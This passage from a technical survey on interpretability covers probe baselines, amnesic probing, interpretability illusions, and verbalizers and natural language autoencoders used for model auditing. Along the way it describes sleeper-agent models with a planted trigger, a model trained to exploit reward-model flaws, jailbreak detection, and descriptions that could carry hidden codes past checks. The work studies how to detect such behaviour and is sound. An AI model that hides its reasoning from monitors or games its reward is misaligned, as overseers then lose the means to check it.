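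In Steerling-8B, the concept module sits between the transformer layers and the output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

Suppose "aspirin" has a score of 5.0, with 3.2 from a medicine concept, 0.8 from a chemistry concept and 1.0 from the remainder. Removing the medicine concept necessarily lowers the score to 1.8. A concept layer added after training could use the same arithmetic, but Steerling's transformer layers were trained with the concept module in place. An automated system had labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts.

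The best evidence on how the module affects performance comes from training models with and without it, using amounts of computing power that ranged over three orders of magnitude. The module caused a small performance penalty that stayed the same across that range. As the models grew, they also got better at predicting concepts and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability, because the models differ in many other ways.

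The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "inherently interpretable" might suggest. Madsen and colleagues say that it does not cover every neuron or attention head. The exact sum begins only at the concept module, so how the transformer layers below it identify a text as being about medicine remains as obscure as in any other model. Leakage is also possible. In their example, a "sports" variable carries hidden information about gender, which would make its label incomplete even though the arithmetic was correct.

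The usual objection is that none of this helps with models that already exist. Fitting a concept module to one of them requires fine-tuning, which brings all the uncertainties of the concept layers above. Madsen and colleagues accept that their approach gives weaker guarantees in that case, because fine-tuning has to restructure representations that have already formed. Their results are a reason to train future models differently, but an auditor assessing a model already in use can't retrain it from scratch, because that would produce a different model.

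## Testing whether a probe reads something the model uses

A probe on a frozen model doesn't change the model's computation, but even a probe that detects false statements with 95% accuracy may not be reading something the model uses. The probe may have learned to detect false statements itself, from activations that hold little more than the words of the input. Or the activations may hold the information, but no later layer uses it. Baselines can show whether the probe learned the task itself. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

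### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. There were 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared. ELMo's activations can't encode these labels, so a probe has to memorize which label belongs to which word. A probe trained this way is a sham instrument. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

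selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points, but it can also learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

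Selectivity is less useful for comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorizing easier there. If so, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this, because control accuracy dropped substantially under all three probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one.

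*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal control probe is a lookup table. The paper recommends a measure called information gain instead. The choice may not matter much, because *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that it and the control-task measure have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, instead of accuracy.

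Control tasks also require the randomly labeled items to appear in both the training and test data. If every statement in a true-or-false test is new, no probe can predict its random label, so control accuracy stays near 50% however large the probe is. Assigning the random labels to the cities or people mentioned, instead of to whole statements, would avoid this.

### Description length

Accuracy also ignores how much work the probe had to do. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that work in bits. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far, then use it to compress the next batch. The total cost is

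L = t₁ · log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(label)

where t₁ is the number of labels sent before there is any probe, K is the number of possible labels, and p is the probability the latest probe gives to the correct label.

Without a probe, encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1 bit per label. If one probe learns the rule after 100 examples and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, each remaining label takes 0.0145 bits. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. A probe that needs 800 examples to reach the same accuracy takes about 803 bits in total.

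On ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random labels better. But the part-of-speech labels had a shorter description length, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random labels. One layer up, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embedding layer. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave shorter description lengths for the part-of-speech labels.

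### The raw input and the untrained model

Some properties are easy to predict from the input alone. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on the raw input and on a copy of the model with random weights. Voita and Titov's results allow both comparisons. Their random model kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them.

| Task | Word embeddings only | Random layers | Trained layers |
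|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |

For parts of speech, random layers did nearly as well as trained ones, perhaps because they mix in information about neighbouring words. That makes a probe's score of 97.8% less impressive. Training made a much larger difference for phrases, where the description length was 1,149 kilobits with embeddings only, 1,081 with random layers and 570 with trained ones.

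Sparse autoencoders also need to be compared with a baseline from models with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only when the researchers fed the trained model noise in place of its word embeddings.

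The descriptions of the random models' features may well be accurate. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and a random network preserves a lot of information about which word it received. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference. The gap in scores was wider in small models.

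In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder rather than the model, holding some of its weights at or near random values and training the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe used a few features to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers edited the model through the features.

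Training the autoencoder may still achieve something. One of the shams let each feature direction move until its cosine similarity to its random start fell to 0.8, which allows a component of 0.6 in some learned direction. But trained autoencoders also did poorly on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, and three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance.

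### Two features that always agree

None of these baselines can tell whether the model uses what a probe finds. A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows why. It takes a number x, computes three activations and combines them:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The activations h₁ and h₃ always agree, but only h₃ affects the output. A probe can read x perfectly from either one, with the same selectivity and description length. To test which one affects the output, an experimenter can run the network on x = 1 and replace h₁ or h₃, one at a time, with its value from a run on x = 5.

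| What the experimenter copies | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

A probe trained on all three activations would probably split its weight between h₁ and h₃, because they carry the same signal. Deleting the direction it found would set both activations, and therefore the output, to zero. The experimenter would correctly conclude that the model uses something in that direction, but half of the direction has no effect on the output.

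### Removing and adding the probe's direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied removal to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. For a probe with direction w, removal replaces the activations h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

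| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT seems to need part-of-speech information at this layer. A probe can also find where phrases start, with accuracy well above the 59% it would get by guessing, but removing that information did no harm. The dependency result is harder to interpret because BERT has 768 activations per token, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything.

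These figures come from text in which BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little on the task it was trained for. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property, though they compared only six properties.

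Removing a property can overstate its importance to the model, because the removal may also delete other information that correlates with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its final step. That restored performance for most properties but not for dependencies. Removal can also understate a property's importance. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, so that removing one copy changes nothing.

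Steering adds the direction instead of removing it. If adding a probe's "false statement" direction makes a model reject true statements, the output responds to that direction, but the model may never use it in ordinary operation. In the tiny network, h₂ is zero for every input, yet adding 2 to it raises the output by 4. Deleting h₂ has no effect, which correctly shows that the network doesn't use it.

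### Patches that open an unused path

Some directions pass all of these tests and are still misleading. One example is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the ignored h₁ with the unused h₂. A probe can read x from v. Deleting v turns the activations into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output drops to zero. Copying the value along v from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had copied h₃. The patch moves some of the variation in h₁ into h₂, where it can affect the output.

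Makelov and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in the output. Patching one direction in an MLP layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer strengthened that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%.

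They did not reject the method altogether. A direction found the same way in the residual stream reversed the model's preference. Its effect was 140.7% before the same trimming and 127.5% after it. Further experiments on the mechanism supported this result.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that even h₃, the activation the tiny network really uses, would fail the trimming test. Trimming its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and they didn't rescale the trimmed vector. With rescaling, the output is 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction passes too, because the tiny network's output responds to only one direction and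 trimming turns both candidates into it. The example therefore can't settle whether the test works in larger models.

Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single layer can matter without changing the answer by itself. They had also conceded that which directions count as used in the tiny network depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can swap the used and unused directions. In GPT-2, they argued, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate parts of the model.

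Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest a simpler check, patching the whole state at the same place and comparing the effects. In the tiny network, copying all of h₁ and h₂ leaves the output at 1, but copying only the part along v raises it to 5. Copying only the remaining part, along (1, −1, 0)/√2, would lower the output by 4, which cancels the increase. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

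Copying only the direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) usually affects a model's answer more than copying the whole state. Across 78 tasks in six small models, the direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged whether a film review was positive. Copying the entire state at the verb, at one layer, moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the whole input did, while copying only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far.

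The training objective accounts for most of the excess. DAS usually trains a direction to change the output as much as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained a direction to match the whole-state effect, its effect was close to that target. The difference between the average activations of two classes, which involves no training on outputs, also came close. Even the GPT-2 direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), so some of its strength may come from the training. Researchers who report a learned direction's effect should also report the whole-state effect.

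### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The directions discussed so far are straight lines through the activations, but a model may encode some information nonlinearly. More flexible maps could capture that information, but they create a worse problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that match a network to a proposed algorithm. The experimenter uses a reversible map to translate activations into the algorithm's variables, changes a variable, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. The score is the share of cases in which it does.

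Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, almost any network matches any algorithm perfectly. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output. Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variables itself and then choose activations that produce the desired answer. The intervention does change the network's activations, but the algorithm's variables are computed by the map. A probe that learns its task fails in the same way, and this test was supposed to rule out that failure.

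They also showed this in practice with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. Their maps still scored 100% on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John.

One response is to allow only linear maps, for which the proof doesn't hold. This assumes the model encodes the information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts aren't encoded that way. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Barez and colleagues suggest that when a complex probe finds a property in pure noise, the test set was probably too small. More test data would expose memorization, but not a map that has learned to carry out the algorithm on new inputs.

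The map's complexity may be more informative. Sutter and colleagues found that as a language model trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. This fits the idea behind description length, although they see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. An experimenter can at least fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights. If it scores just as well there, the result is no evidence about what the trained model learned.

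### Whether a probe works in a new setting

In the tiny network, a probe on h₁ works only as long as h₁ and h₃ agree. If they differed on a new kind of input, the probe would read h₁ while the model used h₃. A probe's original test score may not reveal this kind of failure.

Some probes work well on inputs unlike those used to build them. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. The probe was the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts, for example a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" None of these prompts contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the probe separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUC above 0.99.

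MacDiarmid and colleagues think the probe worked because the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate the two groups. The probe is therefore a good alarm for these models, but its success is weak evidence that it reads an intention to do harm. Researchers had also planted the behaviour deliberately, and a dangerous tendency that arose in ordinary training might change the activations less. The hallucination detectors of Obeso and colleagues raise a similar doubt because they also work on text from other models.

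Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders generalized poorly across tasks. Barez and colleagues report that probes built at one stage of a model's training perform worse at another, because the directions that represent features change. They also warn that a steering direction found with one dataset, model or task may not work with another. A probe built for the original model therefore needs retesting after any fine-tuning, including the training of an adapter.

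The most useful test inputs separate the property a probe is meant to detect from whatever usually accompanies it. For a probe that detects false statements, these would include true statements that sound implausible and false ones that many people believe. If the probe classifies the popular falsehoods as true, it may be reading how familiar a claim sounds.

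## Testing models that put activations into words

A probe detects only what its training labels cover, so someone has to suspect a problem before building one. A verbalizer describes activations in sentences, which can include things nobody thought to test for. It reads only copies of the activations, so it doesn't change the original computation. The main risk is that the verbalizer, which is itself a language model with broad knowledge, draws on that knowledge instead of the activations and writes a convincing description they don't support.

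### Putting an activation into a prompt

To make a language model describe an activation, researchers write a prompt with a placeholder, such as "What is the meaning of X?". They then replace the embedding of X, the list of numbers that enters the first layer, with the activation, and the model continues the prompt. The activation has to be the same length as the embedding it replaces, so the model that describes it, called the verbalizer, is usually a copy of the original model.

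Patchscopes, an early method, does this without training the verbalizer, but the answer depends heavily on how large the inserted numbers are. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) took a dictionary feature that responds to event-handling code and inserted it into a Llama model that had not been trained as a verbalizer. At one scale the model described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth. At twice that scale it described a device that reports events, and at three times the scale a formal meeting. All three answers were fluent, and nothing in the wording showed which to discard.

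Training improves the verbalizer's answers. Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA in 2024. In this method, researchers fine-tune the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. They know the answers because the activations come from conversations containing an instruction that reveals what the assistant will do. For example, if a user has told the assistant to write a paradox about quantum mechanics, the researchers know what the assistant is about to discuss. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added classification tasks and training on predicting the text around an activation. These additions improved the answers on tasks unlike the training data.

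Pepper and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a small conversion step in front of it:

f(h) = ch + b

Here h is the activation, c is a single number and b is a list of numbers as long as h. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama, c and b together contain 4,097 numbers. The training data were activation directions with known meanings, such as those produced by prompts about 49,637 Wikipedia topics.

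The list b, which is the same for every activation, accounts for about 85% of the improvement in training loss. When Pepper and colleagues inserted a zero activation, the adapter still produced generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. So most of the improvement comes from learning the general style of the labels. A better test than training loss is to have a model write text that fits the description, then check whether the feature responds to that text. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, descriptions from a slightly larger adapter passed 70% of the time. The labels it was trained on passed 50% of the time, or 60% when the researchers added paraphrases of them.

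The adapter also seemed to reveal unspoken steps in reasoning. When asked to complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Across 500 such questions, at least one description named the unstated step in 91% of cases, compared with 56% without training. But the researchers sampled descriptions at every layer and token, and on questions where both methods succeeded, only 4% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name. The verbalizer is also the same Llama model, so it might supply "Plato" from its own knowledge when given an activation that encodes only "author of The Republic".

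### A verbalizer limited to sixteen concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the verbalizer's answers easier to check by restricting what it receives. An encoder compares each token's activations with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and passes on only the 16 strongest matches:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and W_emb turns those values back into a list that a second language model, the decoder, can take as input. The decoder receives this list and a question, but not the raw activations. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, the concepts it selects can't be tailored to a particular answer.

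They trained the encoder and decoder on web text cut into runs of 48 tokens. The original model read the first 32, and the decoder predicted the last 16 from the concepts active in the middle 16 tokens. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the original model assumes about its user.

When the decoder gives a surprising answer, a researcher can look up the concepts behind it. For example, Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, which is good independent evidence that date concepts contribute to it.

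Another finding has weaker support. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. That description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too.

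The limit of 16 concepts can also remove information the decoder needs. Huang and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. On one type of jailbreak, the decoder recognized the dangerous request in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%. On another type, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's recognition rate.

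### Training a natural language autoencoder

All these methods need labels, questions or a behaviour to predict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead judged a description by whether a second model could rebuild the activation from it. Their method, developed at Anthropic, pairs a verbalizer, AV, with a reconstructor, AR. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two activations:

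L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a description sampled from AV(h)

The training has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one.
2. The researchers fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This "warm start" explains 30% to 40% of the variance.
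3. Reinforcement learning drops Claude's descriptions. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and earns a higher reward for those that the reconstructor turns into a closer match. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. The variance explained rises to between 60% and 80%.

Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.7) from one description and (0.8, 0.6) from another. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.08, so training makes the first description more likely. Neither error depends on whether the description is true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. A penalty on KL divergence also helps keep the text readable.

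Verbalizers that work without a question have an advantage over question-answering ones, because no question can hint at the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some question-answering verbalizers, and simple rewordings of a question shifted the verbalizers' scores by about 10%. One verbalizer, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

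### Comparing the verbalizer with a reader of the text

If someone who has read only the prompt can write the same description as the verbalizer, that description is not evidence that the verbalizer conveys privileged information. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. For example, given activations from a text that mentions the United States, the verbalizer had to name the country's currency. The text-only reader was the same language model, given the original text instead of the activations. The table gives the share of correct answers for a LatentQA-style verbalizer.

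| Question | Llama, verbalizer | Llama, text only | Ministral, verbalizer | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| A product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
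| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 and 0.27. The LatentQA-style verbalizer beat the text-only reader on Llama's two athlete questions, but only the first 20 tokens of each answer counted, which favours a verbalizer trained to answer briefly.

The verbalizer must have used the activations, since it had nothing else to work from. But it may only have recovered the prompt's text from them, a problem researchers call text inversion. To test whether that would be enough, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from one layer's activations, then gave the rebuilt prompt to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 0.64. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names text inversion as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

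Li and colleagues then tried facts that the verbalizer could not know. They wrote biographies of invented people and fine-tuned the original model on them. In one version, each person's name suggested their country and tastes, and the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. After they shuffled the facts among the names, it was right 3% of the time. When both the names and the facts were made up, it scored zero on all six attributes. Even when the verbalizer was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names better than those facts.

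The zeros may partly reflect activations that held little of what the model had learned. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a probe trained on the activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38. The result of the reverse experiment is harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the original model, and the verbalizer still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but all of them drew on the verbalizer's own knowledge.

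### Words that are not in the text

Later experiments are more favorable to verbalizers. Many use a Taboo model, a model fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles could name the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on four ordinary models to twelve Taboo versions of those models, without further training. The verbalizers' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and recovered the word for most of their models.

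A reader might guess the word from the hints, so it matters where in the conversation the verbalizer finds it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the word appeared far more often in descriptions of activations from the start of the assistant's turn than from anywhere else. At the start of its first reply, the model hasn't given any hints, so text inversion can't easily explain the result. However, researchers trained the word into the model, and the strong traces left by narrow fine-tuning may make it unusually easy to find.

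Bazzani and Mossing also ran a text-only comparison without any planted behaviour. Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English, using either the text or four to eight descriptions of its own activations from reading that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

This suggests that the activations held information the model did not use when asked directly. The information was not strictly privileged, because Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone. The result of a text-only comparison therefore depends on how good the model reading the text is, so an auditor who wants to know whether a verbalizer adds anything should compare it with the strongest model available.

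### Starting from false descriptions

Training a natural language autoencoder begins with Claude's guesses, so the finished verbalizer might still be repeating the kind of thing Claude wrote. In an August 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers changed the guesses and kept the rest of the training the same.

Reinforcement learning quickly removed irrelevant additions. When every starting description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared completely in under 100 rounds. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, mentions of the city fell to 9% after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. The verbalizer has a limited number of tokens, and words that are the same for every activation don't help the reconstructor.

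The researchers told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text, then trained a second autoencoder on the results, and falsehoods persisted in its descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 divided the finished descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was plausible, meaning correct about the text.

| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
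|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made hardly any true claims. Reinforcement learning also improved the normal autoencoder's reconstructions while making its claims less accurate.

For example, a verbalizer could write "baking" whenever the text is about dogs, and "dogs" whenever it is about baking. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to turn "baking" into the activation for dogs, so the reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

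Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. But these checks would miss a code like the one in the example, because "baking" would still stand for dogs after translation.

The false descriptions in the Qwen experiment were partly correct, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text accurately even when told to lie. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the score, leaving the rest of the description untested.

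Wrong details can be informative too. In another experiment, on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions did not match the text. Yet replacing them with others of the same kind reduced the explained variance by 0.22, compared with 0.07 for rewriting the topic and style.

The August experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's recipe, so its percentages may not apply to large models. Descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate. Their claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, about names 28% and about other details 24%. Yet the autoencoder explained 0.61 of the variance, less than either Qwen autoencoder. The models and judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is further evidence that better reconstruction does not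 mean truer descriptions.

### Reducing false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which were more likely to be true in their tests. On average, deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

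For the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward claims it could confirm from the text and penalize claims it could show to be false. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The verbalizer got worse at naming concepts the researchers had injected into the activations, but results on other tests changed little. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In the 27-billion-parameter experiment, a simpler reward for details that appear in the text raised the share of such details from 12% to 42% without reducing the variance explained.

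These rewards can check only claims about the text, which a text-only reader could have made anyway, and accuracy figures won't reveal this drawback. They cannot check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, and accurate details around that claim may only make it more convincing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, by whether it is both true of the activation and grounded in it.

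Longer training isn't a reliable remedy. Across twelve training runs, Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score rose sharply during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps reconstruct the activation. Someone choosing between versions of a verbalizer should therefore test each one on the intended task.

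### Evidence from steering, debugging and auditing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to test whether a description has anything to do with what the model goes on to write. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

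Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activations at that token. The steering worked about half the time, giving endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other completions were incoherent.

Adding anything related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, so they also tried an edit that did not contain the desired answer. In this test, the user asked for an odd number, but a system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers more common than a random direction did. The set-up was fragile, though, and the original behaviour did not seem to replicate with the public version of the model.

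These experiments support the edited words but not the rest of the description. The description that mentioned the rabbit also mentioned a heading and lines of verse that were not in the prompt. A model can also respond to an added direction that it doesn't normally use, as it can with a probe's direction.

Checking a description against something outside the model provides stronger evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples in the data.

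The researchers also tested whether descriptions help an auditor. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. An AI agent had to find this root cause. Agents with the autoencoder could do so without access to the training data, which agents using earlier tools had not reliably done. Sparse autoencoders did not help. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the flaws, search alone worked well and adding the autoencoder did not improve the results.

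This verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had the same hidden knowledge in its own weights. It may have supplied the answer from those weights instead of reading it from the activations. This would still be a success for an auditor, because the target did have that knowledge, but it would not show that the knowledge was active when the target gave a particular answer.

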